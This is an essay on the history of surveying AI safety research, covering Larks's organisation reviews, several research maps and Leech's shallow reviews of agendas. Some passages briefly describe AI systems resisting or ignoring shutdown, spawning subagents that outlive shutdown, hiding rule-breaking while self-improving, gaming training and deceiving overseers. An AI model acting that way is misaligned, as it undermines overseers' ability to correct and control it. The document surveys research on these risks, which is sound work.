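Larks concentrated on papers because donors could check them, whereas it was hard to say whose outreach had caused the large growth in interest in AI safety. Larks also believed that progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work did this better than popular writing. The first edition left out most blog posts and conferences, but by 2018 Larks was reviewing forum posts alongside academic papers. The 2021 edition includes a short story about what it feels like to be a machine learning algorithm.

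A focus on finished papers works poorly for some organisations. AI Impacts, for example, published much of its research on a wiki that it kept updating. After the 2020 edition, someone from the organisation commented with a link to its own summary of the year, which they thought represented its work better than the posts Larks had listed. They also admitted that the wiki was annoying for a reviewer.

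Judging by past output also puts new organisations at a disadvantage, and Larks thought this was right. In Larks's view, people who know the founders should fund the early years, and strangers should give once there is work to examine, much as a start-up moves from private backers to the stock market. CHAI, for example, was a few months old in 2016 and had over $5 million. Larks gave it nothing, reasoning that if it could not produce much research with that sum, more money was unlikely to help. In 2018, the first year in which Larks reviewed CHAI in detail, Larks found its work impressive enough to donate. The reasoning fails if a group needs a certain size before it can do anything useful, a possibility Larks raised in 2016 but did not pursue.

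#### Samples of the large groups

CHAI's academics published far more than one person could read, so Larks chose the pieces that seemed most interesting. Larks would cover all the output of a small organisation with one report. Larks acknowledged that this selection understated CHAI's output more than any other organisation's.

Entry counts are therefore an unreliable measure of how much alignment research an organization did, or how its output changed over time. The 2021 edition has 12 entries for CHAI and six for the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), one of which is GCRI's statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It has 14 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that mostly studied near-term AI issues, and only three under DeepMind, whose safety team Larks described as very sophisticated. DeepMind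 had eight in the 2018 edition.

#### Near-term problems

Larks gave little credit for work on the problems of existing AI systems unless it also helped with more powerful ones. Larks argued that a self-driving car accident is a local tragedy, which manufacturers already have strong reasons to prevent. On unemployment, Larks argued that technology had always created new jobs as it destroyed old ones, and that a system able to do almost every job would raise the question of human survival first. Larks considered most concern about algorithmic bias political, though somewhat connected to the problem of teaching machines human values.

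The usual argument for near-term work is that it introduces people to the larger risks and builds institutions that could be useful later. Larks found this somewhat disingenuous and feared that it would attract opportunists and put off people who could see that the near-term worries were weak. Larks also thought that some of the resulting policies, such as European privacy law, did harm. These strong opinions affected individual entries. When Klinova and Korinek recommended that AI developers analyse how their work would affect the labour market, Larks called it a mistake to ask engineers to micromanage the economy. The reviews are therefore not a fair summary of near-term research from these years.

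#### Campaigning for public policy

Larks thought that campaigning to the general public probably did more harm than good, because governments make technical policy by consulting experts and industry, and nothing useful would happen until leading AI researchers agreed that it should. Larks argued that pressing for regulation before then could turn those researchers against the campaigners, as had happened to opponents of genetically modified food, and that researchers who resent safety rules are less likely to take voluntary precautions. Larks could think of only one case in which scientists accepted strict safety rules fairly happily, which was nuclear power. Many of the first people to worry about it were scientists, and the rules more or less ended progress in the industry.

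A commenter on the first edition pointed out that this advice makes sense only if things are already going fairly well, and that someone more pessimistic should accept a riskier strategy. The commenter believed that success would require a good part of the population to understand the danger. Larks repeated the argument, which concerns only campaigning, almost unchanged in 2018 and 2021. Larks also reviewed plenty of policy research, and in 2021 gave one of the year's five "excellent paper" verdicts to Hua and Belfield's study of whether European competition law would allow AI companies to cooperate on safety.

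#### Weak papers

By 2018 the field had more money and respect, but also a considerable amount of poor research. Larks said that many papers amounted to "just use ML [machine learning] to learn ethics", and that peer review was extremely bad at stopping them. People usually ignored such work, since doing so took little effort and offended nobody.

Larks argued that staying silent about poor papers was harmful, because they use up scarce funding and may put good researchers off the field, and every reader has to discover separately that they are poor. Several times Larks had learned only by chance that a respected colleague admired work Larks found pointless, or had persuasive arguments against work Larks had admired. Larks still mostly stayed silent, out of a dislike of acting alone and, by 2021, an admitted dislike of conflict. The only exception was telling readers about the policy.

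The criticism that Shah held back at least reached colleagues at CHAI, but Larks left no record of why a paper was missing from the reviews. Larks may have missed it, run out of time, or thought it worthless. The opinions that do appear are often blunter than Shah's. Larks spent most of a long paragraph disputing the economics of a well-known post by Andrew Critch, in which competition between AI companies leads to human extinction. Larks argued that perfect competition is normally good for customers and did not see how it would lead to their deaths.

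### MIRI's secret research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. This was a serious problem for Larks, who judged organisations by their papers. Larks gave arguments for and against the policy. Some results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and donors who insist on publication give researchers a reason to release even those. But an organisation that publishes nothing might be hiding failure, or might simply enjoy having exciting secrets. Major donors could have inspected the work privately and vouched for it, but Larks did not know of any such arrangement.

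Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018, giving the lack of disclosure as the main reason. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 were disappointing and that it was winding them down. Most of its engineers left. In the next edition Larks wrote that this hardly changed the assessment, having already given the secret programme little credit.

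This is one of the few places where a running record can be checked against later events. Larks made the judgement without knowing the outcome, and it held up, but Larks based it on outsiders being unable to evaluate the work, not on a prediction that the work would fail. Larks also followed up Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI. In 2018 it was too early to say whether the students would do anything relevant to safety. Three years later Larks scanned the abstracts of papers by the 2018 and 2019 fellows and found that over half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety since 2019. Only two had written or co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant.

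### Conflicts of interest and missing accounts

Larks began with strict standards about conflicts of interest. In the 2016 review, Larks called the disclosures in Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI "painful to read", because people on the two sides shared a house or were dating co-workers. Larks disclosed an old internship at MIRI, some brief volunteering, an unsuccessful or abandoned job application to FHI, and friendships at many of the organisations. In 2018 Larks listed the organisations where these friends worked and suggested that anyone worried about bias give extra weight to the others.

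By 2021 Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest and could no longer disclose them all individually because of another ethical obligation. Larks instead told readers to assume a possible conflict in every review. One commenter replied that a warning on every review was useless, and suggested labelling the conflict with each organisation as either mild or moderate to strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something similar in an earlier draft, but the obligation made it difficult even to reveal which groups the conflicts involved. The verdicts in the last edition therefore deserve less trust than the earlier ones, and readers cannot tell which to discount. The summaries of papers are less affected, because readers can compare them with the originals.

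In 2021 the University of Oxford had apparently banned FHI from raising funds, so FHI could not share its finances. Larks did not know the exact reason for the ban, guessed that FHI's budget was relatively large, and wrote that due diligence had become very difficult. Larks could still judge the quality of the seven pieces of FHI's work reviewed in the 2021 edition, but had no figures for what they cost.

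This was true of many organisations besides FHI. The 2021 edition gives that year's spending for 11 of its 23 research organisations. The other 12 include OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, where a small donation would have made no difference anyway. The review's purpose was to compare each organisation's output for the year with its budget, but Larks could not do this for about half of them.

### The editions of 2016, 2018 and 2021

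| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | 14 | 18, one of them later withdrawn | 31, including 8 funders and support groups |
| Works discussed individually | Fewer than 30 | About 90 | About 110 |
| Financial test | Recent spending, for three organisations | Reserves, after subtracting promised income from the budget; a year is enough | Reserves, with nothing subtracted; about 18 months is enough |
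| Organisations sent a draft | 6 | 10 | At least 22 |
| Where Larks gave | MIRI and FHI, with less to GCRI | CHAI and GCRI | Long-Term Future Fund |

The reviews soon became too long to read straight through. A commenter asked for a table of contents in 2016, and in 2021 Larks advised against reading the review from start to finish. Larks also moved the explanation of method from the front to the back.

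The reserve figures for 2018 and 2021 are not comparable because Larks calculated them differently. Suppose a hypothetical charity has $1 million in the bank, a budget of $2 million and a promise of $1 million a year from a foundation. The 2018 method subtracts the promised money from the budget and gives one year of reserves, while the 2021 method gives six months. A graph combining the two sets of figures would therefore show such a charity's reserves falling even if its finances had not changed.

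Larks also came to value strategy papers less. These papers, about how the development of AI might go and what to do about it, had been helpful in 2016, but by 2018 Larks was learning something new from fewer of them. In 2021 Larks considered technical papers much more valuable but, as a non-expert, found papers written mainly in words easier to understand and evaluate. Larks admits in some entries to not having followed a step, and in the disclosures to not generally checking proofs.

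By 2021 much of the best research was being done inside companies and many of the charities already had enough money, so Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers would choose the recipients. Larks had joked in the same edition that this replaces the problem of evaluating organisations with that of evaluating an evaluator. The choice was also odd for someone so concerned with disclosure, because Larks had just criticised the fund for omitting two rounds of grants from its website and publishing a total that was about $3.5 million out of date. Larks wrote that the managers had shared adequate information privately and that their support for independent researchers was extremely valuable. Other donors had to take the private information on trust, much as MIRI had asked them to do in 2018.

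### Corrections and objections from readers

The reviews drew more corrections than Shah's newsletter did, partly because the people under review had a reason to check. A board member of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, pointed out that Larks had confused its board with the advisers of a separate fund. Larks corrected both copies of the review. Another reader asked why Redwood Research, a non-profit, appeared in a list of companies. The name was left over from an earlier version of the sentence, and Larks removed it. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common human misconceptions. Larks had mentioned only that its authors used GPT-3 to judge the answers, and one of them commented that every result in the paper came from human judges.

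A more serious omission was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn when the world may be more complicated than any of its hypotheses. MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. When a commenter asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 edition mentioned it, Larks replied that on reflection it did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and perhaps belonged in the review, and mentioned possibly adding it later if there was time. Filing work by organisation probably contributed to the mistake, since work loosely connected to an organisation is easy to leave out of its section.

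Readers also disagreed about what belonged in the field. One asked why Ought still counted as an alignment organisation now that it was building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. A co-founder answered that Elicit tested whether AI could do large tasks by breaking them into steps that people can understand, which might be safer than training a system on the whole task. Another reader complained that, apart from one institute's work, almost none of the listed research dealt with government policy. That was wrong, since nearly all of CSET's 14 entries concern policy or explain AI to policymakers.

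Larks had a mild preference for funding projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which seemed expensive, dysfunctional and overrepresented among funders' favourites. A commenter proposed testing this by comparing similar organisations in different places, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind. Larks doubted that there were enough organisations for a meaningful result, and thought that location adds very little information once a donor has read an organisation's papers. Larks believed, without having checked, that more of the past donations had gone to Bay Area organisations than to others.

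Some readers used the reviews to decide where to donate, as Larks intended. One had needed to assess several charities quickly for a donation-matching scheme, and another said that the 2020 edition had strengthened their inclination to give to the Long-Term Future Fund. But when LessWrong's staff promoted the 2021 edition, they repeated Oliver Habryka's praise of an earlier one as among the most comprehensive bibliographies of alignment research, alongside Shah's spreadsheet. Habryka had an interest in the matter because he headed the organisation behind LessWrong and was a manager of the fund that received Larks's donation. Other readers wanted more help choosing where to give. One asked Larks to rank the organisations, or at least say which ones deserved any funding, and to choose among the research groups for donors who did not want to give through a fund.

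## Maps and overviews of research directions

Shah and Larks recorded existing papers and posts. A map lists problems or possible approaches to them, and can include problems that nobody is working on. Such entries help students looking for a topic, but they are poor evidence of what researchers were doing when the map appeared. Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) avoids this weakness by including only agendas that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently been working on.

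### The Future of Life Institute's landscape

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, made one of the first detailed maps. Richard Mallah wrote the text, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference and last edited it on 2 January that year. Fifteen researchers gave feedback, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. Mallah wanted it to be "a comprehensive map and reference set for the field" and cited more than 480 works.

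Mallah borrowed heavily from four earlier documents. Two were agendas from MIRI, one on agent foundations and one on machine learning. The others were *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and FLI's own list of research priorities. Mallah sorted their contents into five branches:

- Foundations: the mathematics and philosophy of rational agents, including decision theory.
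- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validation: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- Security: protecting systems against attack and misuse, and containing them.
- Control: ways for people to oversee, interrupt and correct a system.

Validation takes up more than half of the text. Merging the agendas also broke them up. Amodei and colleagues had set out five problems. Mallah put negative side effects and safe exploration in one part of the Validation branch, made reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, a separate part, and put robustness to new conditions in a third. Mallah put scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when human attention is scarce, under Control. A reader of the map cannot easily see that these five problems once formed a single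 agenda.

#### One branch followed to its end

The longest paths in the map have six levels. One of them runs as follows:

1. Validation.
2. Averting instrumental incentives. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more time, power and resources, so a capable system has a reason to seek them whatever its goal is.
3. Domesticity. Designers give the system an incentive to have little effect on its surroundings.
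4. Impact measures. These quantify how much a system changes the world, or could change it.
5. Impact regularisers. These penalise the system for changing the world.
6. Defined or learned impact regularisers. Either the designers choose the measure of change in advance, or the system learns about side effects from several tasks in similar surroundings and applies this knowledge to new ones.

A simple version of the defined kind compares the world with a baseline, such as its state before the system acted:

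adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (change from the baseline)

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for walking round a vase and 11 for knocking it over and arriving sooner. Breaking the vase counts as 4 units of change. If λ is 0.5, the shortcut is worth 11 − (0.5 × 4) = 9 points, so the robot walks round. If λ is 0.1, the shortcut is worth 11 − (0.1 × 4) = 10.6 points, so the robot breaks the vase. The designers have to choose λ. They also have to decide what counts as change, which is much harder.

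#### How an entry works

In the interactive version, *AI Safety Research Landscape*, moving the mouse over a node shows a definition, and clicking on it shows a longer discussion. Orange lines join related nodes, and each line has an explanation of the connection. In the text, every node has a numbered section, usually with references and pointers to other sections.

Some nodes have no references. One is "Safety Technique Awareness", the idea that an AI system skilled at programming could study the techniques in the map and apply them to itself. On the diagram it looks much like "Corrigibility", on which several groups had published. Mallah warned that most of the techniques were still exploratory, but a reader has to open each entry to find out whether anyone had started working on that technique.

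The maker of a tree also has to choose one place for each item. Mallah put the theory of logical uncertainty under Foundations, and logical induction, the method that Larks had praised in 2016, four levels down in Validation. To compensate, the entry on logical uncertainty has pointers to six other sections. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants while the two act together, has one node under Validation and another under Control, so a count of nodes includes it twice.

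#### The value alignment map

In the 2017 text, value alignment was one of six parts of Validation. FLI then named a whole second map after the term, *Value Alignment Research Landscape*, and added papers on ethics and governance to the sources. Its reason was that beneficial AI depends on the ends people choose for it and the politics and rules around it, as well as on solving the technical problems. In a February podcast, the Future of Life Institute (2018) described value alignment in the same broad way, as including ethics, technical safety research and international coordination.

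The second map therefore has a wider scope than the first. FLI had left most of governance out of the first map, so the governance entries in the second are not evidence that research on the subject had grown in the meantime.

### Maps and surveys of solutions and problems

Alexey Turchin mapped proposed solutions to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across many different tasks. He started by illustrating a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which sorted the proposals into social constraints, external constraints on a system, and internal constraints in its design. Turchin kept these categories and added three more: using AI to create safe AI, combining several layers of protection, and general requirements for any theory of AI safety. He also separated simple solutions from complex ones. People already know how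 to carry out simple solutions, such as not building AI, but Turchin thought most of them were weak. Complex solutions could be much stronger but might not be ready in time.

Turchin thought one of the map's main uses was to show empty cells, which could prompt people to invent new solutions. He filled some cells with his own ideas, such as controlling an AI system by limiting its ability to improve itself, much as operators regulate the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He credited Ben Goertzel with the idea of catching a dangerous system at the start of its self-improvement, when it is already breaking rules but is not yet clever enough to hide it. Turchin acknowledged that this would fail if a system's goal became harmful only as the system grew. The map therefore places one person's suggestions next to proposals that others had developed at length. A reader asked for a link from every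 box to a document explaining it, but Turchin had added only some. If a box has no link, a historian can't tell who had the idea or whether anyone pursued it.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, also started from Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which they considered extensive but out of date. They drew a diagram connecting nine lists of problems, three of which they inferred from recent publications, including the one for their own university in Australia. The diagram shows that most of Mallah's branches came from FLI's earlier priorities, which already included validity, verification, security and control, so only Foundations was a new heading.

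Everitt and colleagues then grouped the problems into seven clusters and matched different names for the same thing. They noted, for example, that MIRI's "error-tolerant design" meant corrigibility and that DeepMind's work on safe interruption was closely connected to it. For most clusters, a later section covers possible solutions. The section on corrigibility describes three ways to stop a system from resisting shutdown. Designers can adjust its rewards so that it has nothing to gain or lose by being switched off, or build it to act as if it will never be switched off. They can also leave it uncertain about its own goal, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. This last kind of system may ignore the order if it thinks the person is making a mistake, and researchers disagreed about whether this was desirable or a flaw.

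The review is organised by problem, so it could include work from outside the safety organisations, such as a method by Katz and colleagues that verified the behaviour of neural networks with 300 nodes. It also lists five problems that had received less attention. One is that a system might create subagents to help it, and these might keep running after somebody shuts the original down.

The number of boxes under a heading in the FLI map reflects how finely Mallah divided the subject, and is a poor guide to how much research existed. He divided impact measures into nine further nodes. In their review a year later, Everitt and colleagues wrote two sentences on penalising impact, and in one of them they said that measuring it remained a major open question.

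### Nanda's overview of motives

Neel Nanda had spent months trying to get into alignment research and had found it confusing. Nanda (2021), in *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, therefore sorted the field by researchers' reasons for doing their work. Nanda saw five types:

- addressing a specific account of how AGI could cause a catastrophe;
- developing a plan for building safe AGI;
- doing work that seems useful in many possible futures, such as interpretability;
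- clarifying confused concepts;
- recruiting and supporting more researchers.

Grouping research by motive can explain why two people who agree about the danger do completely different work, but it is less suited to showing agreement on methods. Nanda noted that researchers often pursue the same robustly useful approach for very different reasons, so a single entry on interpretability covers people who may have little else in common.

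Nanda originally described three plans for safe AGI as the "most prominent". A commenter asked why corrigibility was missing, and Nanda changed the introduction to present the three as the plans he knew most about, had seen the most work on, and thought most worth learning. He also explained that an entry needed at least one researcher and some concrete work, and that corrigibility seemed to be an aim rather than a plan. The commenter approved of the new wording but pointed to work on corrigibility by MIRI and Christiano, and to several of the commenter's own papers. The new introduction makes a much weaker claim about the field, so the corrected version is the better one to cite. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, carries a similar warning that it is probably biased towards the areas its author knows best.

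Nanda also left out Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI because he had not read enough of it, and said he did not mean the omission as a criticism. Less than a year later, two other compilers gave Byrnes's work an entry and dated its start to March 2021, nine months before Nanda's overview.

### Who was doing what, and why, in 2022

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland compiled *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). They thought no good source on the subject existed and spent about 75 hours making one. Larsen wrote about 85% of it, mostly while on a research training programme under John Wentworth.

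Their table has 24 rows and four columns. Six of the rows, in simplified wording, give an idea of the whole:

| Approach | Problem focus | Current approach | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | Giving AI the right objective, among others | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and many independent projects | About 20 FTE (full-time equivalents), marked as uncertain |
| David Krueger | Systems that learn the wrong goal | Examples from experiments, and study of how networks generalise | An academic lab with 7 students |
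| DeepMind | Many, including oversight | Many, including debate between AI systems | Over 1,000 FTE in the company, 20–25 on alignment |
| Externalized Reasoning Oversight | Deception | Make an AI reason in ordinary language, then check the reasoning | About one person's project for a summer |
| MIRI | Many, including deception | Mathematical research on goals and agency | 11 research staff |
| OpenAI | Oversight of systems that people struggle to evaluate | Training on human feedback, then automating alignment research | 100 capabilities and 30 alignment researchers |

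The table's rows mix organisations, individual academics and ideas. The team sizes are some of the most useful figures in any of these maps, but readers can't simply add them up, because some are full-time equivalents, others count students or technical staff, and a few are guesses. The table is most useful for showing how small an effort was at the time. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland put the work on externalised reasoning at about one person for a summer, although they knew that others were trying the approach. By March 2026, at least one non-profit, Geodesic Research, was concentrating on monitoring models' written reasoning.

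Below the table, most entries have a summary and an opinion, and some explain the motivation. The opinions depend heavily on the compilers' forecasts, which they stated. Larsen put the chance that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would scale to AGI at about 95%, and so saw little use in approaches designed for some other kind of system. Lifland, who had once worked at Ought, estimated the chance that one part of its plan, supervising the steps of an AI's reasoning, would succeed. Lifland gave a 10% chance that systems trained this way could compete with others, a 3% chance that they would then also be much safer, and a 1% chance that Ought would then build AGI or strongly influence whoever did:

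0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%

These were off-the-cuff numbers, and Lifland added that even such a small chance might be worthwhile given the stakes. The entry is an unusually precise record of where a compiler and a research group disagreed.

Larsen and Lifland expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them, as many did. The two revised the entries on DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations after people there commented, and copied the description of the Fund for Alignment Research from a comment by one of its board members. Some entries are therefore close to an organisation's own account, while others give an outsider's understanding, and notes in the text usually indicate which.

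The compilers included only a few academics and admitted leaving out many independent researchers. They also left out groups they did not know enough about, or had not realised were trying to reduce existential risk. Corrigibility has no row, though it had its own node in Mallah's map and its own cluster in the 2018 review. The word appears only once in the table, in MIRI's row, as something MIRI thought ran against the nature of capable systems. A table like this one can easily leave out a problem that several people work on separately rather than as a team.

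### Maps of organisations

The best-known current map of the field shows organisations, programmes and projects. It went online in 2023, and *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a redesigned version at AISafety.com. Listings fall into 16 categories, including conceptual research, empirical research, funding, podcasts and advocacy.

The makers wrote down an inclusion rule for the earlier version, *AI Safety World*. An entry had to aim to reduce existential risk from AI, have produced at least one output towards that aim, and still be active. New projects by teams with a good record could qualify before producing anything. The makers usually grouped individuals under their organisation or research agenda, and had not decided when a person should have a separate entry.

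Robertson did not restate this rule in 2025 but asked readers to suggest additions and corrections. By 25 March 2026 the map no longer followed the rule closely. It included DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company listed only for capabilities research, and Paul Christiano's blog, which its listing described as no longer active. In 2026 the map seems to have included whatever a newcomer would find useful. If each listing is counted once, under its first category, the map had 40 entries for training and education, 33 for funding and 23 for conceptual research. These counts are a better guide to the institutions around the research than to the research itself, since a two-week course and a large laboratory each count as one entry.

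AI Watch, a database of people, organisations and products in AI safety, has looser rules for inclusion. Its author wrote of having no firm criteria, but generally looking for people with new or original public output on the subject, such as a paper, a flowchart or even a Facebook post. An independent researcher is more likely to appear there than on AISafety.com's map.

A map of organisations without dates on its entries also doesn't show when they changed. In 2022, MIRI's row in Larsen and Lifland's table described mathematical research. In March 2026, AISafety.com's map described MIRI as focusing on policy and public outreach. A reader with both records can tell that the change happened between them, but the later map alone gives no date. Robertson's team did add a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, so at least some endings remain visible.

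### Which maps survive in dated versions

| Map | Date | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| FLI landscape, text | 2 January 2017, version 0.41 | One fixed version |
| FLI interactive maps | None in their introductions | The maps as last changed |
| Everitt and colleagues | 22 May 2018, second version | The second version, with the first still on arXiv |
| Nanda's overview | 15 December 2021 | The post, with later edits |
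| Larsen and Lifland | Last noted update in autumn 2022 | The edited post, with some changes marked |
| AISafety.com | Last updated 25 March 2026 | The current map and its graveyard |
| Singapore Consensus | 2025 and 2026 | Separate editions |

On the EA Forum, a reader asked whether anyone had reviewed FLI's map for accuracy or published a newer version. According to a reply in *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*, nobody outside FLI had reviewed it, but FLI had planned an update. Mallah had asked the person replying to help with a new edition, which he wanted to turn into a "Body of Knowledge" for the field. Larsen did produce an update, in an interview on the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, so anyone who wants to compare it with the 2022 table has to listen and take notes.

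Nanda's longer draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, is the most confusing of the surviving overviews. Nanda has marked it as partly published, otherwise abandoned and "extremely out of date", and it still has gaps labelled "TODO". Near the top, it describes Nanda as an intern at DeepMind, but several pages later it says he has recently started work under Chris Olah, which he did at Anthropic. The summary still describes the three plans for safe AGI as the most prominent, although Nanda corrected this in the published post. The draft therefore combines text from at least two different times, so a historian can't treat it as a record of a single moment.

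The Singapore Consensus is easier to use because each edition is a separate document that readers can still cite after a new one appears. Anyone who wants to know what AISafety.com's map looked like in the summer of 2025 will probably need a saved copy. *Singapore Consensus 2026* also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, with ten principles that range from giving an agent as few permissions as possible to keeping people in charge of it.

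## The shallow reviews of research agendas, 2023–2025

By late 2023, Larks had stopped reviewing and Larsen and Lifland's table was more than a year old. Gavin Leech and colleagues made a new list because they thought most existing maps were too old to guide anyone. They also thought the field had almost no common knowledge of what everyone was doing, what people had abandoned and why, or which projects were old ones under new names. The active agendas had changed completely since Leech entered the field five years earlier.

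Leech described the 2023 review as mostly an index, too long to read straight through. Readers could search it for a name or topic, or copy it and cut it down to their own list. The team published further editions in 2024 and 2025, each time changing the entries and the method of finding work.

### Why the compilers chose agendas

Leech wrote for readers such as someone who had heard an exciting idea at a conference and wondered what had become of it, or someone who had just read a surprising post and wanted to know who else worked on the subject and roughly how many of them there were. It is hard to find this out from a review arranged by organisation, like Larks's, because the people working on one idea may belong to several groups. A list of papers, like Shah's spreadsheet, doesn't show how many people are involved or whether they have stopped. Leech therefore gave each line of work one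 entry, regardless of who was doing it.

The compilers have never had a firm test for what counts as an agenda. In 2023, one entry covered a single person, Victor Levoso, who had $86,000 to study whether a Google system had really learned to learn, while another covered about 1,000 people across the industry. Some groups did not fit because they were pursuing many ideas at once, and Leech put six of them, including DeepMind's alignment team, in a separate miscellaneous section.

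*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls the agenda "an odd unit" and notes that one researcher may work on several. The compilers suspected that their categories were wrong, or that a tree was the wrong structure, because much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous". The 2025 edition's *Methodology* seems to let shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" define an agenda.

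The definition is so loose that two careful compilers could divide the same papers quite differently. The 2025 team split and merged many agendas while writing the entries. They listed a paper by Miles Wang and colleagues, on why a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in others, under OpenAI and under three different agendas. This helps readers find the paper, but it means the agendas are not separate groups of papers or people.

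### What got into the 2023 review

The review could include only agendas Leech had heard of, so its contents depended partly on whom Leech knew. Leech joked about not going to parties and therefore probably being a couple of months behind. Leech also disclosed often working with the Alignment of Complex Systems Group (ACS), which has two entries, and having worked with the team behind shard theory, which has one. Someone with different colleagues might have produced a noticeably different list, especially of the smallest projects.

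Leech left out three large bodies of work:

- Governance and advocacy. Leech thought much of it was good, but that it attracted attention anyway.
- Secret work.
- Research by academics and ordinary laboratories that did not describe it as alignment. Leech had not gone looking for it, and acknowledged that there was a notable amount.

The last exclusion matters most to historians of the technical work because it depends on vocabulary, as the arXiv searches did in 2025. The review is therefore much better evidence of what a particular community was doing than of how much relevant research existed.

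Leech originally wanted to cover only alignment. Others pointed out that this would exclude most of the work, including evals and the less ambitious kinds of interpretability, so Leech widened the scope to "technical AGI safety". Governance was out of scope, but the review included the AI Objectives Institute, which planned in part to study how regulation "aligns" corporations.

Leech expected the review to contain more than ten inaccurate claims and asked readers to complain. Someone working on causal models of agents explained that their agenda had four to eight full-time researchers, depending on how one counted doctoral students' time. The compilers promised to edit the entry, which now gives 4–8.

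### One entry, field by field

The entry on the Open Agency Architecture, a plan associated with David "davidad" Dalrymple, shows what the 2023 format could and could not record. In simplified wording, it contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary | An AI builds a detailed simulation of the world that people can understand. People say which futures they prefer, and the AI makes plans that provably respect the broad outlines of those preferences |
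| Theory of change | Specify the AI's concepts, describe physical situations in formal terms, and verify long sequences of actions, the last two on an unprecedented scale |
| Some names | Davidad, Evan Miyazono, Daniel Windham |
| Estimated FTEs | 5? |
| Outputs in 2023 | Several teams worked out the details a bit more |
| Critiques | Soares |
| Funded by | The estate of Peter Eckersley, a future funder of Atlas Computing, and "the might of the post-Cummings British state" |
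| Five operational criteria | ? |
| Resources | Very roughly £50 million |

The summary is useful because it explains in one sentence a plan that would take most readers an afternoon to work through. The theory of change is less helpful because it is a list of very difficult things that would all have to work. Leech added that the plan avoids the well-known problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, but needs a solution to another, matching the model's concepts to human ones.

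The staff and money fields make sense only when read together. One entry lists £50 million and five people, which would be £10 million each, so the money can hardly be a year's spending by those people. The British government had presumably set it aside for a future programme. In other entries, the figure can be a single grant, an organisation's annual income, or the value of a company's computing power. Leech listed Redwood Research's $5.3 million budget for the previous year in two entries, so adding up the column would count it twice.

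The 2023 review mistakenly listed a comment by Soares as a critique. In the comment, Soares said explicitly that it was an attempt to summarise part of the plan. A reader reported the error under the 2023 review, but the 2024 edition repeated it, and the reader pasted the same complaint there.

#### The question marks

Leech took the five operational criteria, such as trustworthy leadership and good security, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. All 54 entries with the full set of fields have a question mark on the line for these criteria. Leech included the line to remind readers how little people in the field know about one another, and never meant to score anyone.

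The other question marks stand for things that the compilers really did not know:

| Field | Entries with only a question mark, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Resources | 20 |
| Funders | 17 |
| Staff | 12 |
| Critiques | 8 |
| Outputs | 6 |

In another 15 entries, the staff estimate is a number followed by a question mark, as in the example above. The critiques field is also blank in 12 entries. Leech did not explain how a blank differs from a question mark, so a reader can't tell whether the compilers searched and found nothing or didn't search. The 2024 edition is clearer, because many of its entries say "not found".

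#### Imputed theories of change

For many agendas, Leech could quote or paraphrase the researchers' own account of how their work would help. The largest agenda, adjusting models by rewarding good output, had no such account. Most big AI companies were doing this, but as far as Leech had seen, none had stated what would have to be true for it to make much more powerful systems safe.

Leech therefore supplied the assumptions and labelled them "imputed assumptions". They included that progress would be smooth, that dangerous abilities would be harder to achieve than alignment, and that models would not develop goals of their own during training. Leech then added a "steelman", the best case for the approach, which was that developers can see and correct some of the ways a model games its training, and that this might greatly reduce the risk.

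An imputed theory of change is a compiler's reconstruction, and the people doing the work might reject it. The 2024 edition kept the word "imputed". The 2025 edition drops it and puts nearly the same list of assumptions under "General theory of change", in quotation marks, which Leech had often used in 2023 for a group's own words. A historian who read only the 2025 edition could easily quote this passage as the industry's reasoning, though most of it is Leech's.

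### What changed in 2024

The second edition had about 300 links, compared with about 200 in the first. For the first edition, the compilers had relied mainly on what they had heard of. For the second, they searched arXiv and machine learning conference programmes, partly to find people who did not post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and reviewed the top 100 by novelty and karma (a score based on readers' votes), which made unpopular posts less likely to be reviewed.

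The compilers' inclusion rule became "vibes", meaning whether something seemed relevant to them. This is probably just a more candid description of the judgement behind the 2023 rule, though it sounds looser. The larger change was that the candidates now included papers by people they did not know.

The fields changed as follows:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's operational criteria | Listed, never scored | Dropped as clutter | None |
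| Money | Resources, often a guess | Publicly announced funding for 2023–24 | Names of funders only |
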